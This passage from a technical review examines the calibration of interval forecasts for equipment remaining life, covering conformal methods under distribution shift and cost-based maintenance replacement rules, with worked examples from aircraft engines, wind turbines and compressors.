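Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast. A correct forecast has its stated coverage in each of these groups, and in groups based on anything else the forecaster took into account, such as the route or flight conditions. A safety engineer could collect all engines whose lower bound was between 20 and 40 cycles and count how many failed before reaching their bound. Robinson's forecasts would be enough to do this.

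*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) extends auto-calibration from whole distributions to intervals. A 90% interval with bounds L and U is auto-calibrated if, among all units given those bounds, 5% fail before L and 5% fail after U. The definition counts early and late failures separately, so too few of one cannot offset too many of the other.

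As with whole distributions, this is hard to check directly, so Allen and colleagues test a somewhat weaker property. They estimate what the bounds should have been, using a regression that assumes only that higher bounds go with longer lives. They then measure miscalibration by how much the estimated bounds improve the average interval score.

The constant-width interval from an earlier section covered 90% overall but only 80% of the young engines. Its average interval score is about 53, whereas correct intervals for young engines and for those near failure would average 37. The 16-point difference is due to miscalibration that the overall coverage does not show.

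### When conditions change

Suppose an airline calibrates its intervals on 80 short-haul and 20 long-haul engines. Forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 cycles for short-haul engines and 15 for long-haul, so an interval of ±12 cycles covers 90% of this fleet. If 80% of the airline's new engines then fly long-haul, the same interval covers only 66% of the new engines.

*Weighted conformal prediction*, introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), can correct this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain the ordinary method by imagining that someone has shuffled the new case in among the calibration cases, where it is equally likely to be any of them. After the airline's change, the new engine is more likely to be one of the long-haul engines. The weighted method gives each calibration engine the weight

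w(x) = how common x is in the new conditions / how common x was in the old ones.

Here long-haul engines get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and short-haul engines get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The interval widens to about ±23 cycles, and coverage returns to 90%. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for cases like this, where only the shares of known groups change.

By a common rule of thumb, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 engines to about 31. The unknown error of a new long-haul engine also carries 4/104 of the total weight, so a finite lower bound can have a coverage level of at most about 96%, compared with 99% without weighting.

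*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states that the guarantee requires the analyst to know w(x), which in practice usually means estimating it, and units with the same inputs to have the same distribution of outcomes as before. If the analyst cannot specify the change, the lost coverage is still bounded, but the bound depends on how much the old and new distributions differ. Weighting also needs some calibration engines from the new conditions, and an airline that has never flown from a desert has no desert engines to weight more heavily.

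The second requirement is a serious obstacle to predicting remaining life. Two engines with identical readings today can have very different remaining lives if one will fly short routes and the other long ones. Future load was the largest source of uncertainty in Sankararaman and Goebel's analysis. If the airline changes its routes, the same readings no longer correspond to the same remaining life as before, and the weights do not help unless the planned routes are among the model's inputs.

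*Adaptive conformal inference* avoids both requirements by learning from its own misses. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each outcome, the method updates its working error level α(t):

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ · (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working level from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.1%.

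The long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this is a weaker guarantee, because it concerns the average over the whole series and not the next forecast. The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so with these settings the miss rate over T outcomes is within 0.91/(γT) of its target. Reducing that margin to one percentage point takes 9,100 outcomes.

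Gibbs and Candès also gave a bound for shorter periods. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), this bound requires a known amount of change, data from a particular kind of random process and a model that is never retrained, none of which is realistic. The method in the 2022 paper has none of these requirements.

Wind-speed forecasts suit this approach because the actual wind speed is known within hours. An engine's failure time may not be known for years, and it is never known if mechanics replace the engine before it fails. Operators of a safety-critical fleet could also discover that their lower bounds on failure time were too late only when engines failed before them.

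### Wind turbines and compressors in service

In *Probabilistic forecasting of wind turbine remaining useful life using conformalised quantile regression*, Eftekhari Milani, Zappalá and colleagues (2026) tested two forms of conformalized quantile regression on simulated and real failures. The older method, a neural network that Javanmardi and Hüllermeier designed for C-MAPSS, predicts remaining life directly from sensor readings. The new method, by Eftekhari Milani and colleagues, first combines the readings into a single smoothed measure of wear. On FD001 the two were nearly equal. At the 80% level, the older method covered 88% of outcomes with intervals averaging 31 cycles, and the new one covered 83% with intervals averaging 32 cycles.

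The real data came from a Texas wind farm with 100 turbines, six of which had suitable gearbox bearing failures. The researchers forecast each failure with a model trained on three of the other five turbines and calibrated on the remaining two. The table gives the share of days on which the 80% interval contained the true remaining life, then the interval's average width in days.

| Turbine | Life (days) | Older method | New method |
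|---|---|---|---|
| WT6 | 734 | 45%, 1,009 | 76%, 830 |
| WT1 | 1,145 | 94%, 1,210 | 80%, 580 |
| WT5 | 1,147 | 98%, 1,282 | 94%, 599 |
| WT2 | 1,587 | 92%, 1,102 | 93%, 632 |
| WT3 | 1,603 | 91%, 1,193 | 88%, 751 |
| WT4 | 1,608 | 87%, 1,190 | 86%, 586 |

The new method was much more accurate in the field, with a typical error of 159 days against 462. Results on the simulated engines did not show this difference. But the method's average prediction interval for turbine WT6 was longer than the turbine's whole life, so it was little help in planning a repair.

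Average coverage over the six turbines was above 80% for both methods, and both did worst on WT6, the turbine that failed first. Singling out the earliest failure again means selecting by outcome, and even a perfect forecaster would probably have had some trouble with WT6. This explains the older method's result less well, because its intervals missed on more than half of the days even though they were wider than the turbine's life.

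The 80% coverage was never guaranteed, because the intervals were calibrated on two turbines. Those turbines supply thousands of daily errors but only two independent histories, and the larger of two errors supports a coverage level of 67% at most. An 80% guarantee needs at least four turbines. Eftekhari Milani and colleagues also mention an earlier model for offshore gearbox pumps whose 97.5% intervals covered only about 73% of outcomes.

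*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* seems to report better results. Its model was trained on two compressors on one airliner, which lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 flight hours. The 95% intervals covered 93% of the test windows for a compressor from another position on the same aircraft (which lasted about 9,700 hours), 97% for one from the same position on another aircraft (about 6,600 hours), and 95% for one that differed in both position and aircraft (about 11,300 hours).

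These figures need some qualification because each describes a single compressor, whose windows share most of their errors. The records also came from planned removals, so the model learned to predict when mechanics would remove a compressor, which may be well before it would have failed.

The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and the researchers converted it to hours using each test compressor's known total life. An operator doesn't have that number. Suppose a compressor has run for 5,000 hours and the interval for the remaining fraction is 0.4 to 0.6. If its total life is known to be 10,000 hours, it has 4,000 to 6,000 hours left. If its total life is unknown, the same fractions give a range of about 3,300 to 7,500 hours. The conversion leaves coverage unchanged but makes the intervals look much sharper than they would be in use.

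The study's most useful finding may be that an unusually irregular early decline in health is a warning sign of large prediction errors. When the researchers predicted each of 18 compressors from the other 17, three had average errors of roughly 900 to 1,300 hours, compared with a mean of 412 hours for all 18. All three showed this irregular decline, which an operator could notice within the first fifth of the records. Compressors with this pattern are a legitimate group for a separate coverage check, because identifying them requires only information available at the time, but three compressors are too few to calibrate the group.

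### Faults absent from the data

Salinas-Camus and colleagues' test on engines with an unfamiliar fan fault, described earlier, showed that coverage can fall quickly when a fault is absent from the model's training data. Many prognostic models assume a fixed list of failure modes and training records that label each failure with its mode. But companies often discard failed equipment without finding out why it failed, as Fu, Disanayaka Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes*.

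The method sorts past failures into groups by their sensor histories, without labels or a fixed number of groups. It uses a Dirichlet process, a probability model that always leaves some chance that the next unit belongs to a new group. After N units this chance is c/(N + c), where c controls how readily new groups form. With c at 5 and 100 past failures, it is about 5%. A neural network then predicts remaining life from the readings and the inferred group, and the grouping and the network update each other as data arrive. On simulated data and aircraft engines, the method matched or beat existing ones.

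This could help an operator notice that a machine is behaving unlike any other, but until some units with the new fault have failed, there is no evidence of how long such units last. The method also assumes that one failure mode dominates each unit's whole life, and it can detect a new mode only if the sensors respond to it.

Every interval therefore accounts only for the failure modes its model represents. Suppose a model correctly gives an engine a 0.1% chance of failing within 30 flights from the faults it represents. If other faults cause a failure once in 10,000 flights, they add another 0.3% over those 30 flights, and the true risk is four times the stated one.

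Conformal prediction is less vulnerable to faults that are rare but not new. If a fault has always affected one engine in 10,000, it will probably be missing from a calibration set of 999 engines, but the 99.9% guarantee still holds because the calibration engines and future engines are still exchangeable. The guarantee fails when the fault is new to the fleet, for example because a supplier has changed a part.

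A fault can cause a fatal failure with little warning, as a helicopter accident in Norway shows. On 29 April 2016 an Airbus EC 225 carrying workers from an offshore oil platform lost its main rotor in flight near the island of Turøy, and all 13 people on board died. In its 2018 final report, the Accident Investigation Board Norway traced the accident to a fatigue fracture in one of the eight second-stage planet gears of the main gearbox. The crack began at a tiny pit in the gear's surface and grew mostly below the surface.

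The helicopter's condition monitoring included a system that records vibration and magnetic detectors that collect the metal particles a damaged gear is expected to shed into the gearbox oil. Neither gave a warning. The crack released few particles before the gear broke, and the investigators concluded that the maintenance procedures and monitoring systems of the time were unlikely to detect a fracture that developed in this way. They also found that the fracture differed from what the designers and certifiers had expected.

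Those readings would have given a forecasting model no basis for distinguishing this gearbox from a healthy one, and a narrow interval would have been no more trustworthy than a wide one. Maintenance records also offered little help, because mechanics rejected most of these gears before they reached their intended life, and the manufacturer did not routinely examine the rejected gears. A similar gear had broken on a related helicopter off Scotland in 2009, killing 16 people, so even after Turøy there were only two such accidents to train a model on.

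## From a forecast to a replacement date

To choose a replacement date from a predictive distribution, the operator also needs to know the cost of a failure and the cost of discarding a part that still works. Depending on these costs, the operator needs either a quantile of the forecast or the failure rate it implies, and a standard 95% interval may provide neither.

### When lateness costs money by the cycle

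Suppose each unused cycle of life costs a, and each cycle between a failure and the planned replacement costs b. This fits a pump that stands idle until its scheduled overhaul. Let F(t) be the forecast probability of failure by cycle t. To find the best date, consider postponing it by one cycle:

1. If the part is still working at t, which has probability 1 − F(t), postponing saves a.
2. If the part has already failed, which has probability F(t), postponing costs another b.
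3. Postponing therefore pays as long as a · (1 − F(t)) is greater than b · F(t). The two are equal when F(t) = a/(a + b).

The best date is thus the a/(a + b) quantile of the forecast. If a late cycle costs 19 times as much as an unused one, this is the 5% quantile, or 95% lower bound. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces this result to work from 1978 and notes that each user's ratio of costs determines the right quantile. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) argues that the forecast itself is the whole distribution, and that any single-number forecast is a decision based on someone's losses.

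An operator with these costs does not need the upper end of a two-sided interval. The lower end of a 95% interval is the 2.5% quantile, which is the best replacement date only if a late cycle costs 39 times as much as an unused one. Few users of 95% intervals have checked whether their costs fit this ratio.

A cautious level can cost more than it saves. Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration*, adapted the C-MAPSS data to simulate measuring instruments that drift and need readjustment. A readjustment cost 1, and letting an instrument drift out of tolerance cost 5. On FD001, acting on the 10% quantile instead of a point forecast cut the number of violations from 90 to 26, but it raised the number of readjustments from 743 to 2,386 and the total cost from 1,193 to 2,516. Each violation avoided took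 about 26 extra readjustments, so the cautious rule would have paid only if a violation cost more than 26 times as much as a readjustment. (The two forecasts came from different networks, so the level may not explain the whole difference.)

### When a failure costs a lump sum

An engine that fails in flight does most of its damage at once, however long ago the operator should have replaced it. Suppose a failure costs a lump sum K, and each unused cycle still costs a. The relevant quantity is now the failure rate, the probability that a part that has survived to cycle t fails in the next cycle:

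h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

where f is the density of the forecast. One more cycle of use is worth a and carries an expected failure cost of K · h(t). If the failure rate rises with age, the operator should keep the part until h(t) = a/K.

For example, suppose an engine's life is normally distributed with a mean of 100 cycles and a standard deviation of 20, and a failure costs as much as 1,000 unused cycles. The failure rate reaches 1 in 1,000 per cycle at cycle 51, by which time the engine has a 0.7% chance of having failed.

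With lump-sum costs, no single quantile is right for every engine. If the correct forecast were N(100, 5), the best date would be cycle 85, with a failure probability of 0.15%; if it were N(100, 40), cycle 14 would be best, with a probability of 1.6%. An operator who receives only a 95% lower bound has to assume a shape for the distribution to work out these dates.

Choosing a replacement date sometimes requires the whole forecast distribution. Suppose an engine has a 2% chance of a manufacturing fault that causes failure around cycle 30, with a standard deviation of 3, and otherwise lasts about 150 cycles, with a standard deviation of 10. The failure rate first reaches 1 in 1,000 just before cycle 26, and replacing the engine then has an expected loss equivalent to 123 unused cycles. But the failure rate falls again after the early peak, and running the engine to cycle 123 has an expected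 loss of only 50, even with the 2% risk of early failure. When a forecast has several peaks, the operator has to compare the total expected loss for each candidate date.

### Three forecasts of the same engine

The cost of a badly calibrated forecast depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the true distribution of an engine's life in cycles is N(100, 20), and three operators each replace such an engine at the 5% quantile of their own forecast. The table gives their expected costs, in units of the cost of one unused cycle, first when each late cycle costs 19 and then when each failure costs 1,000.

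| Forecast | Replacement date | Real chance of failure by then | Cost, late cycles at 19 | Cost, failure at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, N(100, 20) | 67 | 5% | 41 | 83 |
| Overconfident, N(100, 5) | 92 | 34% | 99 | 353 |
| Underconfident, N(100, 40) | 34 | 0.05% | 66 | 66 |

The overconfident forecast is the most expensive under both kinds of cost. The underconfident one is safe but wastes about two thirds of the engine's life.

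In the last column, however, the underconfident forecast beats the calibrated one, because 5% is the wrong level when a failure costs 1,000 and the forecast's excessive width happens to compensate. If the three operators instead apply the failure-rate rule to their own forecasts, the calibrated forecast is best again.

| Forecast | Replacement date | Real chance of failure by then | Cost, failure at 1,000 |
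|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 51 | 0.7% | 56 |
| Overconfident | 85 | 23% | 247 |
| Underconfident | 14 | under 0.01% | 86 |

An operator who finds that wide intervals work well in practice may therefore simply have chosen too high a quantile.

### Replacing parts repeatedly

So far, the value of an unused cycle has been a given number. For a machine that needs a new part whenever the old one goes, it follows from the cost of all future replacements. The renewal-reward theorem, which *Optimal maintenance schedule for a wind turbine with aging components* (2020) applies to gearboxes, states that the long-run cost per cycle equals the average cost of one part's life divided by its average length. If a planned replacement costs c and a failure costs K more, replacing every part at age t gives

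C(t) = (c + K · F(t)) / (average cycles of use per part).

The operator should choose the t that minimizes C(t). Moradi, Drent and colleagues (2026), in *Risk or Replace*, trace this approach to work by Barlow and Hunter in 1960. According to *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026), there is exactly one best age if the failure rate rises without limit.

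At that age, K · h(t) = C(t). This is the failure-rate rule with C(t), the long-run cost per cycle, in place of *a*. Each extra cycle of use postpones all future replacements by one cycle, which saves C(t). If the failure rate never rises, as with parts that fail only from random shocks, K · h(t) stays below C(t) and planned replacement is pointless.

Suppose a planned replacement costs 100, a failure costs 1,000 more, and part lives are normally distributed with a mean of 100 cycles and a standard deviation of 20. The best replacement age is 57 cycles, at a long-run cost of 2.04 per cycle. Running every part to failure would cost 11 per cycle. An operator who knew each failure date in advance would use nearly every cycle and pay about 1 per cycle.

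The calculation divides the parts' average cost by their average life. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* that some studies instead average each part's cost per cycle. If one part costs 100 and lasts 100 cycles, and another costs 1,100 and lasts 20, the true long-run cost is 10 per cycle, while the average of the two ratios is 28.

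Kamariotis and colleagues also found that researchers often misapply the long-run rule to sensor-based forecasts. Many put one engine's forecast into the formula for C(t), and so assume that every future engine will have the same forecast. The correct method uses the engine's own forecast for its failure rate and the whole fleet's lifetimes for the value of a cycle. In the example, an unusually healthy engine with a forecast of N(150, 10) should run to cycle 126, but the mistaken method would replace it at 122. The difference is small here, but the correct method did better in their simulations.

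The replacement policy depends on the long-run cost, which itself depends on the policy, so the operator has to start from an estimate of the cost. Kamariotis and colleagues suggest a value between the cost without monitoring and the cost with perfect foresight. In the example these two costs are 2.04 and 1, which give replacement at cycles 57 and 51, so a rough estimate is good enough.

### Maintenance slots, spare parts and the option to wait

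Airlines can replace an engine only when the aircraft is on the ground with a crew available. Kamariotis and colleagues consider a decision every 5 to 10 flights realistic. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, derive a rule for this case by comparing replacement now with replacement at the next slot. If the next slot is Δ cycles away, r is the long-run cost per cycle and p is the forecast probability of failure before that slot, the operator should replace the part now if

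r · Δ < p · (K + r · (Δ − m)),

where m is the average time to failure among parts that fail before the next slot. The left side is the value of running the part until the next slot. The right side is the expected loss from failure, including the part of the interval that a failed part would not complete.

With r at 2.04, K at 1,000 and slots every 10 cycles, the rule is to replace the engine once p exceeds about 2%. An engine with a life of N(100, 20) that reaches cycle 50 has a 1.7% chance of failing by cycle 60, so it should stay in service. If it reaches cycle 60, its chance of failing in the next 10 cycles is 4.5%, so the operator should replace it then.

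A popular alternative sets the threshold too high, at the cost of a planned replacement divided by the full cost of a failure. Here that is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, which would delay replacement to cycle 70 and raise the long-run cost by 17%. This rule compares the full cost of a replacement with the risk in one interval. But the operator will soon have to pay for the replacement anyway, so waiting saves only the value of one more interval of use. In simulations, Kamariotis and colleagues found that the best threshold was below this ratio for every combination of costs they tried.

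Replacing several parts together can justify an earlier date. Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Branching out*, consider machines that stop when any one of several parts fails, where each maintenance visit has a fixed cost however many parts the mechanics replace. If that fixed cost is 60 and a cycle of use is worth 2, it can be worth replacing a second part up to about 30 cycles early while the machine is open. Mechanics can also replace parts early during an unplanned stop. *Condition-based maintenance at both scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2016) analyses a rule under which they replace a worn part during such a stop only if the next scheduled slot is far enough away.

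Moradi and colleagues give the operator a damage level instead of a date. At each planned visit, the operator replaces a part if its measured damage is within a safety margin of the failure threshold. Parts wear at different rates, so the margin depends on the current estimate of each part's rate. The extra cost of not knowing the true rate shrinks to zero as part lifetimes and costs become large relative to the time between visits, so this result is least reassuring for parts that last only a few visits.

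If a spare part takes time to arrive, the operator has to decide earlier, when the forecast is usually wider. Suppose the machine runs until the part fails, storing a spare costs 1 per cycle, and each cycle the machine stands idle without one costs 19. The cost of a late spare now grows with each cycle, so the quantile rule applies and the spare should arrive at the 5% quantile. For a life of N(100, 20), that is about cycle 67, so with a delivery time of 20 cycles the operator should order at about cycle 47. Koutas and Straub (2025) derive a similar rule for repeated orders, with a correction for the time the machine spends idle.

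Waiting can also be worthwhile because it brings more data. Suppose an engine has a 3% chance of failing in the next 10 cycles, a failure costs 1,000 and a cycle of use is worth 2. Running to the next slot gains 20 but has an expected failure cost of 30, so under the one-step rule the engine should be replaced now. But suppose sensor readings during those 10 cycles will show whether the engine is one of the 90% that can safely run for another 50. Waiting then gains a further 90 on average, which is more than enough to justify the risk.

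Koutas and Straub acknowledge that their rule leaves out the option of waiting for new readings and therefore tends to schedule replacements too early. Waiting helps only if the new readings can change the decision and arrive before the failure. For a fault like the one in the Turøy gearbox, which the sensors hardly registered, waiting would have added risk without any benefit.

### Theoretical grounds for acting on intervals

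The rules above minimize average cost and need a distribution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that prediction sets, which include intervals, suit a decision maker who instead wants a guarantee that the result will be at least as good as a stated value with probability 1 − α, and wants that value to be as high as possible on average. In finance, this guaranteed value is called the value at risk.

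They prove that if the decision maker knows only that the set contains the outcome with probability 1 − α, and α is below 0.5, the best policy is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. No other policy does better against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. They also prove that, with a set designed for the decision at hand, this policy does as well as the best policy based on the full distribution.

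The second result depends on choosing the right set. Suppose an operator wants as many cycles of use as possible and regards any failure as worse than any early replacement. If the engine's life is distributed as N(100, 20) cycles, the usual 90% interval is 67 to 133 cycles, and the worst-case policy replaces the engine at 67. Half of the permitted 10% error is used to exclude lives above 133 cycles, which does not allow a later replacement. The best 90% set contains all lives above 74 cycles, which gives seven more cycles of use with the same guarantee.

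Kiyani and colleagues also give a conformal algorithm, which assumes exchangeability as usual. Its guarantee is only marginal, so the optimization can raise the failure rate for some engines and lower it for others. Suppose engine lives are normally distributed with mean 100, with a standard deviation of 5 in half the fleet and 20 in the other half, and the permitted failure rate is 5% overall. Letting 8.5% of the less predictable engines fail, but only 1.5% of the more predictable ones, gives the latest average replacement date. The theory also allows a separate guarantee for each group chosen in advance, which seems essential for a safety-critical fleet.

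Value at risk also ignores how bad the remaining outcomes are. With the same α, the operator in the example would choose cycle 74 whether a failure destroyed the engine or the whole aircraft.

For an operator who minimizes average cost, the corresponding theory concerns calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls a forecast decision-calibrated for a set of cost functions if the average cost it predicts for each relevant decision rule equals the actual average cost. An operator whose costs are in the set does at least as well, on average, by acting as if such a forecast were true as by using a rule designed for other costs in the set. The operator also knows the average cost in advance. The overconfident forecast above gets this cost wrong. Someone who trusts N(100, 5) and follows the quantile rule replaces the engine at cycle 92, expecting a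 cost of 10, but pays 99.

Fully calibrating a forecast can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcome categories. Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration needs far less data if the user chooses among a limited number of actions. Their theory covers categories, so an engineer would have to divide remaining life into classes, such as failure before the next slot, before the one after, or later. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can still require impractical computation, but this should matter little with three classes.

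The theory also assumes that the cost does not depend on the model's inputs. This assumption fails for an airline if the route is one of the inputs and failure over an ocean costs more than failure near an airport. Both properties also hold only on average.

### A price or a limit on failure

Many people would object to all these cost rules because no sum of money makes up for a death, so K has no correct value. The usual reply is to leave safety out of the cost calculation and set a maximum probability of failure, as regulators do. The operator then chooses the cheapest date within that limit. For a life of N(100, 20) and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the latest permitted date is cycle 38, well before the cost-based dates of 51 and 57. With a limit of 5%, either cost-based date would come first, so the limit would have no effect.

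A limit on risk still implies a value for preventing a failure. The failure rate at cycle 38 is about 1 in 5,900, so an operator who replaces the engine then is treating one failure as equivalent to 5,900 unused cycles. For a more predictable engine with a life of N(100, 5), the same limit permits use until cycle 85 and implies a value of only about 1,500 cycles. The operator could therefore prevent more failures for the same money by allowing slightly more risk on the unpredictable engines and less on the predictable ones. That would leave some passengers less well protected than others, so someone who values equal protection has a good reason to keep the same limit for everyone. A regulator who sets a limit still has to answer the ethical question, but can do so without putting a sum of money on a life.

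A limit must also specify the period it covers. A common rule, described by Koutas and Straub, is to replace a part when a chosen quantile of its remaining life falls before the next slot. At the 5% level with slots every 10 cycles, an engine with a life of N(100, 20) would stay in service at cycle 60 and be due for replacement at cycle 70. Its total chance of failing by then is 6.7%. If the operator applied the same 5% level before every flight, replacement would wait until cycle 107, and 64% of such engines would fail first. Each check covers only the risk ahead and leaves out the risks the engine has already survived. An operator who wants to limit failures over a part's whole life has to set the total in advance and divide it among the intervals.

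Strict limits also make miscalibration more dangerous, because they depend on the far tail of the forecast. An operator who applied the 1 in 1,000 limit to the overconfident forecast, N(100, 5), would replace the engine at cycle 85, by which point the real probability of failure is 22%. With the underconfident forecast, N(100, 40), the permitted date would fall before cycle zero, so the engine could never enter service.

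## Interval forecasts in maintenance planning and operation

Most studies of decisions based on failure forecasts simulate both the engines and their maintenance. Researchers train a model on some of the C-MAPSS run-to-failure records, apply a planning rule to its forecasts for the remaining engines, and add up the costs. To show that calibration improves decisions, a study would have to change the calibration of the forecasts while keeping their accuracy, the planning rule and the cost assumptions the same. Published studies usually compare whole maintenance policies, so a reported gain may have causes other than calibration.

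### Point forecasts with a tuned safety factor

A planner can allow for uncertainty without any interval. *Alarm-based predictive maintenance scheduling for aircraft engines* (De Pater, Reijns and Mitici, 2022) uses a neural network that predicts a single failure date and updates it daily. When the predicted remaining life falls below 49 days, an alarm prompts the planner to schedule maintenance within 44% of the predicted time. If the model predicts 45 more days, for example, the planner looks for a slot in the next 20. A search algorithm chose both numbers to minimize simulated costs, apparently on the same engines used to evaluate the policy, which would make the policy look better than it is.

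The simulated fleet had 20 twin-engine aircraft, each flying once a day for ten years. Each aircraft had a maintenance slot every 10 to 20 days, and mechanics needed a week's notice and could work on only one engine a day. A failure cost five times as much as planned maintenance. The fleet had 13.6 failures per decade on average, compared with 0.1 if the planner knew every failure date in advance, and its costs were 24% higher than in that case.

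De Pater and colleagues examined twelve failures from one simulated decade. In every case, maintenance by the first target date would have prevented the failure, but the planner missed that date. Six engines had no maintenance slot available in time, and in the other six cases another engine had taken the slot. They conclude that more maintenance capacity would reduce failures.

The model also overestimated the remaining life of all twelve engines, by 4 to 24 days, which contributed to the alarms coming when the engines had only 21 to 42 days left. The planner with perfect forecasts received alarms 70 days ahead, so part of the 24% difference in cost comes from longer notice.

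The 44% factor is the same for every engine, so it does not help a planner judge which of two engines is more likely to fail first when only one maintenance slot is available.

### Planning with a full distribution

In *Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics*, Mitici, de Pater and colleagues (2023) ran a network with Monte Carlo dropout 1,000 times per forecast and gave the results to a planner as a distribution of remaining life. The planner then chose maintenance slots for 50 engines by minimizing expected cost per flight. The 95% intervals covered 88% to 94% of outcomes across the four groups of engines used for planning, so they were somewhat too narrow overall.

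The two studies look like a test of point forecasts against distributions, but their simulations differ in other ways.

| | Point forecasts (2022) | Distributions (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure, relative to planned maintenance | 5 | 5 |
| Extra cost of an emergency slot, on the same scale | 100 | 1 |
| Notice needed for maintenance | 7 days | None for an emergency slot |
| Failures per ten years | 13.6 | 0.003 |
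| Cost above that of perfect forecasts | 24% | 14% |

In the earlier study, an emergency slot cost as much as 20 failures, and the planner never used one. In the later study, the planner used about 30 emergency slots per decade. Cheaper emergency slots could therefore explain much of the fall in failures.

Mitici and colleagues mainly compare their approach with a policy that ignores sensor data and schedules replacements by engine age, using the lifetimes of 568 past engines. They report that their approach reduced costs by 53% and replacements by 32%, and that the age-based policy led to 62 failures per decade. The comparison shows that sensor data are useful, but not how much the distribution adds beyond a good point forecast.

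The saving also seems to be smaller than 53%. Fifty engines flying daily for ten years make 182,500 flights. The reported percentages and wasted lifetimes are consistent if engines last about 220 flights on average and each percentage is relative to the smaller of the two numbers compared. On those assumptions, the fleet needs about 870 replacements with perfect forecasts, 960 with the predictive plan and 1,270 with the age-based plan. Including failures and emergency slots, the costs are roughly 8,700, 9,900 and 15,200. The age-based plan costs 53% more than the predictive plan, so the predictive plan saves about 35%. A 53% saving would have required nearly halving the number of replacements.

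The simulation produced 26 engine failures in 10,000 decades, or about three per million replacements. But it drew all its engines from the same 141 records, and reusing those records adds no information about other engines. Even if none of 141 engines fails under a policy, the failure rate for new engines could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

Poor calibration may partly explain the low failure count. For the four engines that Mitici and colleagues describe in detail, the 99% intervals were 59 to 63 cycles wide with 125 cycles left, and still 53 to 64 cycles wide with 25 left. By then the average prediction for each engine was within about six cycles of the truth, so the intervals were probably much too wide. Each interval started at zero, and the planning rule called for immediate replacement. The reported totals imply that the plan discarded engines with about 30 cycles left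 on average. Sharper forecasts near the end of life would let operators use some of those cycles.

Early forecasts could dangerously overestimate an engine's remaining life. For one engine with 55 cycles left, all 1,000 predictions lay between 62 and 123 cycles, so the forecast assigned no probability to the actual failure time. Based on this forecast, the rule would have replaced the engine ten cycles after it failed. The forecast was updated frequently, however, and later sensor readings corrected it about 40 cycles before the engine would have failed, early enough to prevent the failure.

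*Predictive Maintenance Planning Using Renewal Reward Processes and Probabilistic RUL Prognostics* supports this view, applying a similar network and planning rule to turbofan engines. Early forecasts are neither accurate nor sharp, but the replacements planned from them are far in the future and can still be rescheduled. Once the forecast probability of failure in the near future is high enough, the rule consistently recommends immediate replacement.

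### Why the best date fell at the 99% bound

Mitici and colleagues found that the best replacement date was usually close to the lower end of the 99% interval. For one engine, the mean prediction was 114 more cycles, the interval was 83 to 144, and the best time to replace it was after 83. This pattern follows from the chosen costs and is not a general rule.

Under the previous section's failure-rate rule, the critical rate is the long-run cost per cycle divided by the extra cost of a failure. A planned replacement costs 10 and a failure costs 50, so the extra cost is 40. This engine would have run for 245 cycles in total, so the long-run cost is about 10/245 = 0.041 per cycle. The critical rate is then 0.041/40, or about 1 in 1,000 per cycle. For a normal forecast with the same mean and spread, the failure rate reaches that level after about 82 cycles, almost exactly the published date.

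If a failure cost 1,000 instead of 50, the best date would move to about 70 cycles, where the forecast probability of an earlier failure is about 1 in 8,000. A thousand dropout runs are too few to estimate a probability that small. Even the published date depends on the few runs that predicted the shortest lives.

The range is a two-sided prediction interval, although Mitici and colleagues call it a confidence interval. If the forecast were calibrated, 0.5% of failures, not 1%, would occur before the lower end of the range. Mitici and colleagues did not report how often engines failed before that point.

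### Reinforcement learning against a weak alternative

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, can replace the explicit planning rule. *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics* (Lee and Mitici, 2023) trained such a program on forecast distributions for aircraft engines. The program's maintenance schedule cost 29.3% less than replacing each engine at its mean predicted life, prevented 95.6% of unscheduled maintenance and wasted only 12.8 cycles per engine.

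Replacing engines at their mean predicted failure time is a poor baseline, because about half of them fail first if the errors are symmetrical. Suppose engines last about 200 cycles, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 12 cycles, and a failure costs five times as much as a planned replacement. Replacing every engine 25 cycles before its mean prediction would then reduce the cost per cycle by about 60%. The costs in Lee and Mitici's study may differ, but a fair test would compare the learned policy with replacement at a tuned margin before the point forecast.

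### Judging forecasts by what they cost

Kamariotis and colleagues propose judging a forecasting method by the cost of the maintenance decisions it leads to. Their metric is the percentage by which the long-run cost exceeds that of a planner who knows every failure date. They also suggest using this metric to choose a model's settings, so that the settings are chosen to reduce maintenance cost rather than prediction error.

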